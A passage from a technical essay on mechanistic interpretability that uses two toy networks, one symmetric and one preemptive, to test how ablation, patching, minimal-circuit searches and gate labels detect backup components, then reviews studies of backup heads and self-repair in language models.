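So it takes three rounds to discover the backup, and the search works only if the experimenter also looks for removals that restore the output. Someone who looks only for removals that disrupt the output would stop after the first round and conclude that b1 alone produces it.

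Mueller recommends activating components that were off as well as removing those that were on. If we force b2 to 1 in the (0, 0) run, the output turns on in both S and P, so this method finds b2 in both. Denoising does not find b2 in P, because it inserts b2's recorded value, which is 0. Forcing b2 to 1 shows that it *can* produce the output, which is what one needs for a complete list of components, whereas denoising shows whether the value b2 had in the original run could produce it.

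Even when a backup responds, a single removal doesn't show how the response works. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component that seems to switch on as a backup may have been opposing the removed component all along, in proportion to that component's signal. They therefore vary the signal's strength gradually instead of just deleting it.

### States that no input produces

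Dyrkolbotn's doubt about Halpern's definition also applies to the holding test. The test puts P in a state that no input produces, so it may not show how the network normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, raise the same concern about interventions in general. Even when every inserted value comes from a real run, the combination can be new. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a distance r of some center, and that, measured from this center, one run puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one run and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center. Similarly, inserting b2 = 1 from the (0, 1) run into the (1, 1) run of P leaves both b1 and b2 on, which never happens naturally in that network.

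Some of these unnatural states are harmless, for instance if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an intervention may also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. They construct a small network with three hidden units, where a positive score means class A. Natural members of class A activate either the first or the second unit. The researchers shift members of class B by the average difference between the classes, a common type of intervention. The network then classifies one of them as A, as expected, but only because the shifted input activates the third unit, which no natural input activates.

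A hidden pathway could also make S look like P. Suppose we add a unit h to S that turns off the output when a1 is on and b1 is off. Since b1 copies a1, no input activates h, and the network computes the same function. But noising b1 at (1, 1) activates h and turns off the output, as in P, although neither route blocks the other.

h doesn't affect the other two tests. Both leave a1 off, so h doesn't fire and the output is 1. If we turn off a1 in the holding test by lowering x1, an output of 0 proves that lowering x1 changes b2, whatever hidden pathways there may be. If b2 had the same value at (1, 1) and (0, 1), holding it at that value would make no difference, and the output would be 1, as in the normal run on (0, 1). An output of 1 is less conclusive, because a hidden pathway might have turned on the output in a network like P.

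In the original S and P, the unnatural states are harmless for a simpler reason. The output unit takes only b1 and b2 as input. In all three successful tests, this pair is (0, 1) in S and (0, 0) in P, and each network also produces its pair on some ordinary input. Only the combination of the second layer with the first is unusual, and no later unit takes input from the first layer.

We can't check a large network by listing its states, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test ways of detecting them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had relied on them. Measuring how far an inserted activation was from natural ones did not reliably identify these interventions. A better test restricted each later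 unit to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. For the modified S, this test would hold h at 0 and turn the output back on, exposing the false result.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard types relied on units outside their natural range. None did when the intervention replaced a whole activation vector with one from another run. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the check misses most cases where only the combination of values is unnatural. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with at least 80% of those where individual units left their natural range. Having b1 and b2 both on in P is an unnatural combination of this kind, since each unit is on for some input. Liu and Chen also found possible hidden pathways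 in one unmodified model when they trained an intervention that had to avoid the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task relied on units outside their natural range.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The noising test is no evidence that P will someday have b1 off while a1 is on, because no input produces that state. But if the claim is about what will happen when someone removes b1, the test creates the state the claim is about.

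### Deleting b1 for good

Suppose the bank's engineers permanently delete b1, hoping that missed payments (x1) will stop counting and only the debt score (x2) will matter.

| (x1, x2) | All three networks before deletion | S without b1 | P without b1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | grant | grant | grant |
| (0, 1) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| (1, 0) | refuse | grant | grant |
| (1, 1) | refuse | refuse | **grant** |

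In S, the deletion does what the engineers wanted, and the bank now refuses everyone with a high debt score and no one else. In P, the deletion reverses the decision at (1, 1), so missed payments still affect the decision, but now in the applicant's favor. An applicant with a high debt score and a good payment history is refused, while one with the same debt score who has also missed payments gets the loan.

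The connection from a1 to b2 causes this reversal. Before the edit it had no effect on any decision, so an engineer who tested each connection by its effect on the output would have judged it useless. Mueller suggests that for editing or pruning a network, it may be enough to consider the components that directly affect the output. P is a counterexample, because a connection that seemed useless before an edit can determine the decision after it.

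Deleting a1 instead of b1 would have avoided the problem, because it removes both the route to refusal and the block on b2, as setting x1 to 0 for every applicant does. Removing both together is also what made a1 a poor place to test for preemption.

The engineers could also have caught the mistake by computing new explanations after the deletion, although no explanation of any decision before the deletion could have helped them foresee it. For the applicant at (1, 1), the only abductive explanation of P's new decision is {x1}, which means that a high score for missed payments now guarantees a loan.

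## Minimal sufficient circuits can miss the difference too

Patching one unit at a time separates S from P only if the experimenter picks the right unit. A more systematic approach is to apply the idea behind abductive explanations inside the network and search for a minimal set of units that is enough to produce the decision. This search would separate the two if it found both routes in S at (1, 1) and only the first input's route in P.

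Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the idea to a network's components instead of its inputs, and believe they are the first to do so. They keep some components, which can be single units, connections, or the filters of an image network, and fix the rest at replacement values. The kept components form a circuit, which is sufficient if its output is the same as the full network's, or close enough.

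### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that it works over a whole region, and they offer two guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** The removed components keep the same fixed values, and the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in the region. The region might contain every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel.
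- **Patching robustness.** The input stays the same, and the removed components can take any combination of values that some input in the region gives them. The output must again stay within the tolerance.

To prove either guarantee, they connect a copy of the circuit to the full network and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. They tested input robustness on networks for handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and runway images (TaxiNet). The "sampled" circuits come from the same search, but with a check on a few images instead of a proof.

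| Images | Components | Sampled circuit, average size | Sampled circuits that were robust | Proven circuit, average size | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 units | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than half a second each, but most of them failed somewhere in the region. The results for patching robustness were similar. When the search replaced removed components with zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% of the resulting circuits were robust to patching, depending on the dataset. These percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of the circuits in the CIFAR-10 patching test.

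A proven circuit can be large. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size from about 16 of the 34 units to 29.

### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with a network of six components. Its output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The component v1 copies the input x2, v2 and v3 copy the input x1, v4 and v5 compute x1 XOR x2, and v6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel out, so the network returns x2. A circuit counts as sufficient here if it returns x2 for every input.

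| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | {v1, v6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is not subset-minimal because we can remove v2 and v3 together. Abductive explanations are subset-minimal, so "minimal" means subset-minimal from here on.

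The basic search is the deletion algorithm again, with components in place of features. One pass is enough for inputs because fixing more features never destroys a guarantee. For circuits, one pass yields a minimal circuit if the test of sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. The test is not monotonic for the XOR network, where {v1} is sufficient but {v1, v2} is not.

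Finding small circuits is also hard in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input, and that it stays hard for shallow networks. If the circuit must work for every possible input, the problem is in a class that researchers believe is even harder. But an efficient algorithm exists for finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove one component at a time, get interesting results partly because they suit this easier problem.

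With four units, we can simply check every set.

### The minimal circuits at (1, 1)

Let the components be a1, a2, b1 and b2. We always keep the output unit, and we set each removed unit to 0, its value when the input is (0, 0). The kept units recompute their values from their new inputs.

In S, b1 fires if we keep both a1 and b1, and b2 fires if we keep both a2 and b2. A circuit is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains {a1, b1} or {a2, b2}, so these two sets are the minimal sufficient circuits.

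In P, b1 works in the same way. But b2 fires only if we keep a2 and b2 and remove a1, because a1 blocks b2. So a circuit is sufficient if it contains {a1, b1}, or if it contains {a2, b2} but not a1. The minimal circuits are again {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}.

The search therefore returns the same answer for both networks, even though it has access to every unit. The second route qualifies in P because removing a1 also removes the block. If we keep only a2 and b2 on input (1, 1), every unit takes the value it has in an ordinary run on (0, 1). This shows that the second route can produce the output when the first is absent, as any backup can.

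Requiring a circuit to work for all inputs doesn't distinguish P from S. Every unit is then necessary in both networks, since the decision at (1, 0) needs a1 and b1 and the decision at (0, 1) needs a2 and b2. If we treat connections as the components, the search would delete the inhibitory connection from a1 to b2, since it affects no output, and turn P into S.

### Adding a unit can break a circuit

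S and P differ on only one of the 16 sets of units. The set {a1, a2, b2} is sufficient in S but not in P, where a1 blocks b2 and the set has no b1 to replace it. S therefore has seven sufficient circuits and P has six.

Monotonicity also fails at this one set. In P, {a2, b2} is sufficient, but adding a1 makes it insufficient. In S, a circuit is sufficient if it contains either of two pairs, so adding units cannot make a sufficient circuit insufficient.

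Because of this failure, a single pass of the deletion algorithm can return a circuit that isn't minimal. Suppose it visits the units of P in the order b1, a1, a2, b2:

1. Removing b1 breaks the circuit, because a1 still blocks b2. The algorithm keeps b1.
2. Removing a1 turns off b1 but releases b2, so the output stays on. The algorithm removes a1.
3. Removing a2 or b2 would now turn off the output, so it keeps both.

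The algorithm returns {a2, b1, b2}. But with a1 gone, b1 can't fire, so it is now superfluous. The algorithm kept b1 only because it tested b1 before removing a1. A second pass would remove b1.

The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the layers. Hadad and colleagues, following earlier work, start at the output and move back toward the input. In that order, the algorithm always returns {a1, b1} for P, since it tests b1 while a1 is still there. For S it returns whichever route it doesn't dismantle first, so reversing the order within each layer changes the answer. If it starts with the first layer instead, it can return either route in both networks. Someone who runs it once on P in that order could therefore publish the preempted route, {a2, b2}, as the circuit for the decision.

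### Blocking sets

A set of components is a blocking set if replacing them all with reference values changes the decision. A network's blocking sets are the complements of its insufficient circuits.

In S, a blocking set has to break both routes, so it needs at least one of a1 and b1, and at least one of a2 and b2. The minimal blocking sets are {a1, a2}, {a1, b2}, {a2, b1} and {b1, b2}. In P, the minimal blocking sets are {b1}, {a1, a2} and {a1, b2}. {b1} blocks the decision alone, since removing it leaves {a1, a2, b2}. Removing a1 as well would restore the decision, so {a1, b1} isn't a blocking set, although it contains one.

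Hadad and colleagues prove a duality between circuits and blocking sets, similar to the one between abductive and contrastive explanations. If sufficiency is monotonic, a smallest set that meets every blocking set is a smallest sufficient circuit, and a smallest set that meets every sufficient circuit is a smallest blocking set. The same relation then holds between all the minimal sufficient circuits and all the minimal blocking sets.

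The four pairs in S fit this pattern, since {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} are the only minimal sets that meet all four. In P, {a2, b2} is sufficient but doesn't meet the blocking set {b1}. The minimal sets that meet every blocking set in P are {a1, b1} and {a2, b1, b2}. A single pass of the deletion algorithm can return either of these when it visits b1 first. The pattern also fails in the other direction, because meeting both of P's minimal circuits takes two units, while the smallest blocking set has one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because P doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

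However, a blocking set can be defined in two ways, and only one of them is useful here. In their main text, Hadad and colleagues define it as a set whose removal breaks *every* circuit. They prove that, given monotonicity, these are the same sets as those whose removal breaks the whole network. In P, the two definitions differ. Removing b1 breaks the whole network but leaves the circuit {a2, b2} intact, so {b1} is not a blocking set under the stricter definition. To break every circuit, a set only has to include a member of each minimal one. Since S and P have the same minimal circuits, they also have the same blocking sets under that definition.

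Adolfi and colleagues treat these as separate problems. In "circuit ablation", the task is to find units whose removal from the intact network changes its decision. In "necessary circuit", it is to find a set of units that includes at least one unit from every sufficient circuit. For a single input and a limit on size, they prove that circuit ablation is NP-complete. Finding a necessary circuit is at least as hard and may be harder. So circuit ablation, which can distinguish S from P, is if anything the easier problem.

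They also define a problem for decisions that are "over-determined or resilient", where one circuit can take over from another. The problem is to determine whether the decision survives the removal of any k or fewer units from a chosen group. With k = 1 and the group {b1, b2}, the decision survives in S but not in P. With {a1, a2}, it survives in both. This is hard to determine in general but manageable if the group is small, so it is practical for testing a few suspected backups. However, a decision that doesn't survive isn't enough to establish preemption. At (0, 1), removing b2 changes the decision in both networks because nothing else is available to produce it.

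### What the monotonicity theorem requires

Hadad and colleagues give conditions that ensure monotonicity. The circuit must be robust to both inputs and patching, and two further things must be true:

- The region that supplies the replacement values contains the region of inputs.
- The possible activations are "closed under concatenation", which means that if we take some units' values from one run and other units' values from another, the combination also occurs in some run.

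The example so far fails the first condition, because the input is (1, 1) and the replacement values come only from (0, 0). S fails it for the same reason but is still monotonic, so the conditions are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary.

Suppose we meet the first condition by taking replacement values from any input, so that a circuit must preserve the decision whichever input supplied them. In P, {a2, b2} still passes. The removed units a1 and b1 always match, so either both are 0 and b2 fires, or both are 1 and b1 turns on the output. The circuit {a1, b1} passes too, and no smaller circuit does, so the minimal circuits are still the same in S and P. Adding a1 to {a2, b2} still breaks it, because a1 then computes 1 while b1 may still receive a 0.

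No input produces this mismatch, with a1 on and b1 off, which is why the second condition fails. We can enforce that condition by letting the removed units take any combination of values. Then {a2, b2} is no longer sufficient in P, because the replacement values can include a1 on and b1 off. The minimal circuits in P become {a1, b1} and {a2, b1, b2}, while those in S don't change. Sufficiency is now monotonic, because any value a unit computes when kept was already allowed when it was removed. The duality also holds again.

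So a strict enough version of the prime-implicant idea does distinguish the networks. It is also the closest to the original, since an abductive explanation has to hold whatever the other features are. In P, x2 = 1 guarantees the output by ensuring that either b1 or b2 fires, and the circuit {a2, b1, b2} reflects this. But this version distinguishes the networks by considering states that never occur naturally, so it faces the same doubts about unnatural states as other interventions.

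The second condition is also very hard to meet in larger networks. In a plain feedforward network, the values in one layer determine those in the next. The two layers therefore can't vary independently, and the condition can hold only if the later layer stays constant over the whole region. Hadad and colleagues studied minimality on the MNIST network, which has two hidden layers. They let each pixel vary by 0.01 for the inputs and by 0.012 for the replacement values, which meets the first condition. Unless the later layers were constant, we can't use the theorem to determine whether the test was monotonic.

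Their results are compatible with monotonicity. They collected blocking sets of up to three units for 50 images, and calculated the size of the smallest set that contains at least one unit from each blocking set. With a monotonic test, no sufficient circuit can be smaller than this. None of the circuits they found was smaller, and some were that size. But P would pass the same check. Its blocking sets give a lower limit of two units, and both of its minimal circuits have two. To detect preemption in P, we would have to check whether each circuit contains a unit from every blocking set, not just compare the circuits' sizes with the lower limit.

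The result also depends on the region from which we take replacement values. If we took them only from inputs within 0.1 of (1, 1), every removed unit would get the value it already had, and the empty circuit would be sufficient in both networks. Hadad and colleagues found one empty circuit in their experiment and excluded it. A small region around the input works for testing whether a circuit is stable, but it can't reveal a backup that only acts when the input changes substantially.

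### Recorded and recomputed values

In all these tests, the kept units recomputed their values. We could instead hold them at the values recorded in the original run. The paper does this in its proof of the monotonicity theorem, while the program used in the experiments recomputes them. Both methods give the same answer if the kept units don't depend on any removed ones, but they give different answers in P.

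Keeping only b1 or only b2 at its recorded value is the same as denoising it. At (1, 1), the minimal circuits are therefore {b1} and {b2} in S, but only {b1} in P. The list of minimal circuits now shows that two routes were active in S and only one in P.

This version leaves out a1 and a2 because the output unit receives no direct input from them. It identifies the units that delivered the output but not where their signals came from. We can recover the rest by asking the same question about each delivering unit in turn. In P, this leads from b1 back to a1 and then to x1.

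Recorded values can also be used to detect preemption in a case where its other signs disappear. In the earlier variant of P where b1, rather than a1, blocks b2, keeping a1 without b1 does not interfere with the second route. When the kept units recompute their values, a circuit is sufficient exactly when it contains {a1, b1} or {a2, b2}. The same is true of S, so the variant and S agree on all 16 sets.

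| At (1, 1) | S | P | P with b1 blocking b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal circuits, recomputed values | {a1, b1}; {a2, b2} | {a1, b1}; {a2, b2} | {a1, b1}; {a2, b2} |
| Smallest blocking set | two units | **one unit** | two units |
| Monotonic | yes | **no** | yes |
| Minimal circuits, recorded values | {b1}; {b2} | **{b1}** | **{b1}** |

A sufficient circuit that fails to meet some blocking set is a useful warning, because it shows that adding units can break a circuit. Preemption can still occur when no such circuit exists. Finding one doesn't prove preemption either, because the hidden unit h that we added to S earlier, which turns off the output if a1 is on and b1 is off, also makes {b1} a blocking set. The test with recorded values and denoising both give the right answer in that case too.

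## Redundancy measured in trained language models

Evidence for preemption or overdetermination in a language model has to come from experiments, because no one designs the model to contain backups. Most of these experiments use transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model rescales this total and converts it into logits, one score for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

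Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much each component directly adds to a token's logit, which is its direct effect. A possible backup's standing contribution is its direct effect on the right answer while the main component is working. Its response is how much that effect changes when researchers remove the main component. At (1, 1) in the small networks, b2 has a standing contribution of 1 in S and a response of 0 to removing a1. In P, its standing contribution is 0 and its response is 1.

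### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name ("Mary") was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated name ("John"), and it was higher in 99.3% of them.

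They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Three "name movers" copy the right name to the output, while two "negative name movers" lower its logit. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. When they knocked out the name movers, several heads that don't normally copy the name to the output began to do so. They called these "backup name movers."

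These backup heads contribute little before the knockout and respond strongly to it, as b2 does in P, and Mueller cites them as an example of preemption. But the knockout alone doesn't show what had kept their contribution small. Wang and colleagues suspected that backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

### The Hydra effect

A larger model without dropout behaved similarly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 alternatives each time, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20.

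In the middle layers, the later components made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Only part of this compensation came from attention layers that contributed more, as a backup would. The rest came from MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred token and now lowered it less. The balance between the two changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. Compensation was also most predictable at this layer, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes.

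The increase in the attention layers is at least partly like preemption. The change in the MLPs is neither preemption nor overdetermination, because an MLP that stops opposing an answer hasn't produced that answer in another way. McGrath and colleagues illustrate each response with an equation in which the output is x plus a second term. For self-repair, the second term is zero while x has its normal value and supplies that value when x is removed. For erasure, the second term is always −x.

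They also asked whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the components that compensate when it is removed, and suggested that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. Applying his definition would require knowing how much the compensating layers contributed before the removal, but the 70% figure measures only their response to it. Whole layers are also coarse units, since one layer can contain a main head, its backup and a head that suppresses both.

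### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several families of models and used ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own direct effect.

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

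They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Part of the repair occurred even when they removed a head from the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small model. No other head or MLP comes after that layer, so only the final rescaling, called layer normalization, could have compensated.

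This step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the right token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 1, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −1.02, so the logit falls by 0.72 instead of 1. This offsets 28% of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

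When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with an output from unrelated text, the ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they set the output to zero, the ratio exceeded 1 on all of those tokens. Across many layers, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough because the fractions are hard to measure. This repair isn't preemption, because the removed head had not cut off any particular route. It isn't evidence of overdetermination either, since the remaining components may be far too weak to produce the answer alone.

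They also found single neurons that cancel part of an earlier head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated varied between prompts. On the tokens with the greatest repair for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most more than 16% of the time, so this head doesn't seem to have a fixed backup neuron.

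The backup name movers may have a different explanation. On more general text, they sometimes move names while the main heads are intact. They also start moving names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early head reads a signal that a task needs doing, performs the task, and writes a signal that it is done. If someone removes that head, the first signal remains and a later head performs the task. This would be preemption, as in the variant of P where b1 blocks b2. Rushing and Nanda call the idea speculative and mention that some other types of head don't seem to have backups.

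### Dormant backups or constant opposition

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name led by 2.57 logits on their prompts, and that removing all three main name-mover heads reduced this lead by only 0.28. Removing those heads and eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This shows redundancy but not its type, because in both S and P, removing a1 and a2 together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

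To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much removing each head mattered before and after they removed the main heads, then ranked heads by the increase. They scored the ranking by the probability that a random backup ranks above a random head that isn't a backup, so 0.5 is chance. The ranking scored 0.94, while the best of the usual measures on the intact model scored 0.67. When they replaced the main heads in this test with other sets of three heads whose removal caused similar damage, the ranking scored only 0.40, so the method doesn't just find heads that matter in any damaged model.

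They also prove that measurements of individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For instance, b2 in P at (1, 1) gives the same results as a unit connected to nothing. An increase in a component's importance after another is removed doesn't identify preemption either. If we remove a1, removing b2 becomes decisive in both S and P. If we remove b1 instead, b2 becomes decisive only in S, because a1 still blocks it in P, so the method would find the backup in the symmetric network but miss it in the preemptive one.

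In a further, more informative experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and kept the outputs of the heads their method had selected frozen as they were in the intact model. The right name's lead then dropped sharply. This is the holding test from the small networks, and the result is closer to P than to S. If the frozen heads had already been contributing enough, holding them at their original outputs would have preserved the lead.

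Freezing a suppressing head would also prevent recovery, because the head would keep suppressing the answer. This explanation is less likely, though, because a head that suppresses the answer less after the removal usually also matters less, so the selection method ranks it low. This experiment is the best evidence so far that a language model contains something like preemption.

Ahmad and colleagues are more skeptical, since they regard apparent backups as constant opponents, or "counterweights". Their main task asks four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry a little over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal λ in these neurons from its normal value (+1), through neutral (0), to its value for the opposite answer (−1). For each later component, they fitted

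contribution to the answer = constant + γλ.

The responses were gradual, whereas a component that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning they helped the answer more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. In the other 16 it was positive. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. But the interventions differ, and replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as much as deleting a head does.

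The straight line is an approximation, and their appendix shows that smooth curves predict the intermediate values better. A gradual response also doesn't rule out preemption. If we lower a1 gradually in P, b2 jumps from 0 to 1 when a1 reaches one half, but only because b2 is a threshold unit. A graded unit with the output a2 − a1 would rise steadily from 0 to 1. It would still output 0 while the first route was working and take over when that route failed. The inhibitory weight in P is also present before any component is removed, so a constant connection between two components is compatible with preemption.

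The relevant contribution is the one made when the main signal is at full strength. In each of the four models, the counterweight they examine most closely opposed the right answer at that point, so it was not a dormant backup. For the name movers, they report only slopes. Five of seven backup heads had reliably negative slopes, the largest −0.13. A negative slope doesn't show whether a head was opposing the answer, silent, or already helping. Wang and colleagues' observations suggest that the backup heads were nearly silent.

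One of the negative name movers had a slope of −0.89, while the slopes of all seven backup heads add up to about −0.32. Adding the slopes gives only a rough comparison because they include indirect effects, but it suggests that reduced suppression by that head may account for more of the repair than the backup heads do.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. When they cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads showed almost no increase. Losing this direct input therefore doesn't explain the backup response, and some other component probably passes on the effect of the removal. An experimenter who tested only the direct connections would miss the backup response.

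### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), classify the connections in a circuit by how they combine. They call the component at the start of a connection the sender and the one at the end the receiver. Besides AND and OR gates, they define ADDER gates, in which each sender contributes separately to a sum. AND and OR gates need at least two senders, but an ADDER gate can have just one.

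They run two searches for important connections, one by noising and one by denoising, and compare the results:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | AND |
| no | yes | OR |
| yes | yes | ADDER |

They applied this to GPT-2 small on the task with two names, completing a range of years, and grammatical agreement, using three existing search programs. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP estimates the effects of all connections from gradients, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. To check the gate labels, they removed one or two connections to the same receiver. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

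Redundancy also made the usual noising searches less reproducible. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of the resulting circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the task with two names, pairs from EdgePruning's noising search differed by about 90 more connections than pairs from the combined search. The figure was about 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. When either of two connections is enough, the random details of a run can determine which one the search keeps.

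The proportions of the three gates depended on the program, so they can't be used to measure how much of GPT-2 small is redundant. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections, so ADDER connections were the most common. The ADDER gates also had the largest effect on the output.

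Chen and colleagues also aim for two circuits of equal size, because some ADDER connections get the wrong label if one search returns many more connections than the other. But both circuits contain all the ADDER connections, so if they are exactly the same size, the number of AND connections must equal the number of OR connections, whatever the model is doing.

### The labels for S and P

We can apply the same rule to S and P, with (1, 1) as the original input and (0, 0) as the contrasting one. As whole units, a1 and a2 count as OR in both networks. But Chen and colleagues label connections, and these give a more detailed picture:

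| Connection | Label in S | Label in P |
|---|---|---|
| a1 to b1 | OR | ADDER |
| a2 to b2 | OR | OR |
| a1 to b2 | no such connection | not found |
| b1 to y | OR | **ADDER** |
| b2 to y | OR | **not found** |

In P, both searches find the connection from b1 to y, so it counts as ADDER. This fits the definitions, which allow an ADDER gate to have one sender. Neither search finds the connection from b2 to y, because it carries a 0 in the original run. The labels therefore describe what P did at (1, 1), but not its final equation, which is y = b1 OR b2.

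The connection through which a1 blocks b2 doesn't appear either. Turning on a1 can turn b2 off, but more input to an AND, OR or ADDER gate never lowers its output. P is therefore a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that these three gates can represent any circuit. The omission also matters for GPT-2 small, whose circuit for the task with two names includes inhibiting heads and negative name movers.

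The table tests each connection separately, whereas ACDC permanently removes a connection if its loss has no effect. In S, ACDC would remove one of the two connections to y during noising and keep the other, which would then be necessary. Denoising finds both, so the connection kept during noising would count as ADDER and the other as OR. The labels for S and P would then differ only in whether the second connection to y appeared.

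Researchers often call a main head and its backup an OR gate, but a sorting procedure would give them that label only if the backup were already active. A dormant backup would not appear in either search. If a head and its supposed backup both have OR connections to the output, this is evidence against preemption, since both were supplying a useful signal in the original run.

In the circuit that Chen and colleagues recovered, the three main name movers reach the output through ADDER gates. This is how b1 appears in P, but three heads that simply add their contributions would appear the same way. The backup name movers appear as receivers in OR gates, with several inhibiting heads as senders. These gates describe the signals that control the backup heads, not whether the backups and the main heads jointly overdetermine the answer.

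### Has anyone found symmetric overdetermination?

In 2024, Mueller wrote that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. He noted that causes in these models usually have additive effects, so each makes some measurable difference. To demonstrate simultaneous overdetermination, someone would have to find a decision for which two components are both active, each is enough at its original value without the other, and neither blocks the other.

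The OR gates in GPT-2 small come closest to evidence of symmetric overdetermination. Two OR connections to the same receiver are better evidence than two OR units, since a1 and a2 count as OR units even in P. At (1, 1), y has two incoming OR connections in S, but no receiver in P does. Several induction heads, which respond to repeated patterns in the text, have OR connections to the same inhibiting head, so they may overdetermine its behavior.

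But the searches count a connection as important if it changes the model's predictions by more than a set amount, even if it can't restore the original answer by itself. They also average over many prompts, so two connections could pass both tests even if each matters for different sentences. The 2026 studies of backup heads and counterweights don't resolve this, because they focus on components that change when another is removed. So Mueller's statement still appears true of strict overdetermination, although there is now good evidence of partial redundancy.

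His description of backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption needs more qualification. The freezing experiment supports it for the backup name movers. But the Hydra effect also includes MLPs that reduce their suppression, and normalization can produce repair without any backup component.

### Why partial contributions blur the distinction

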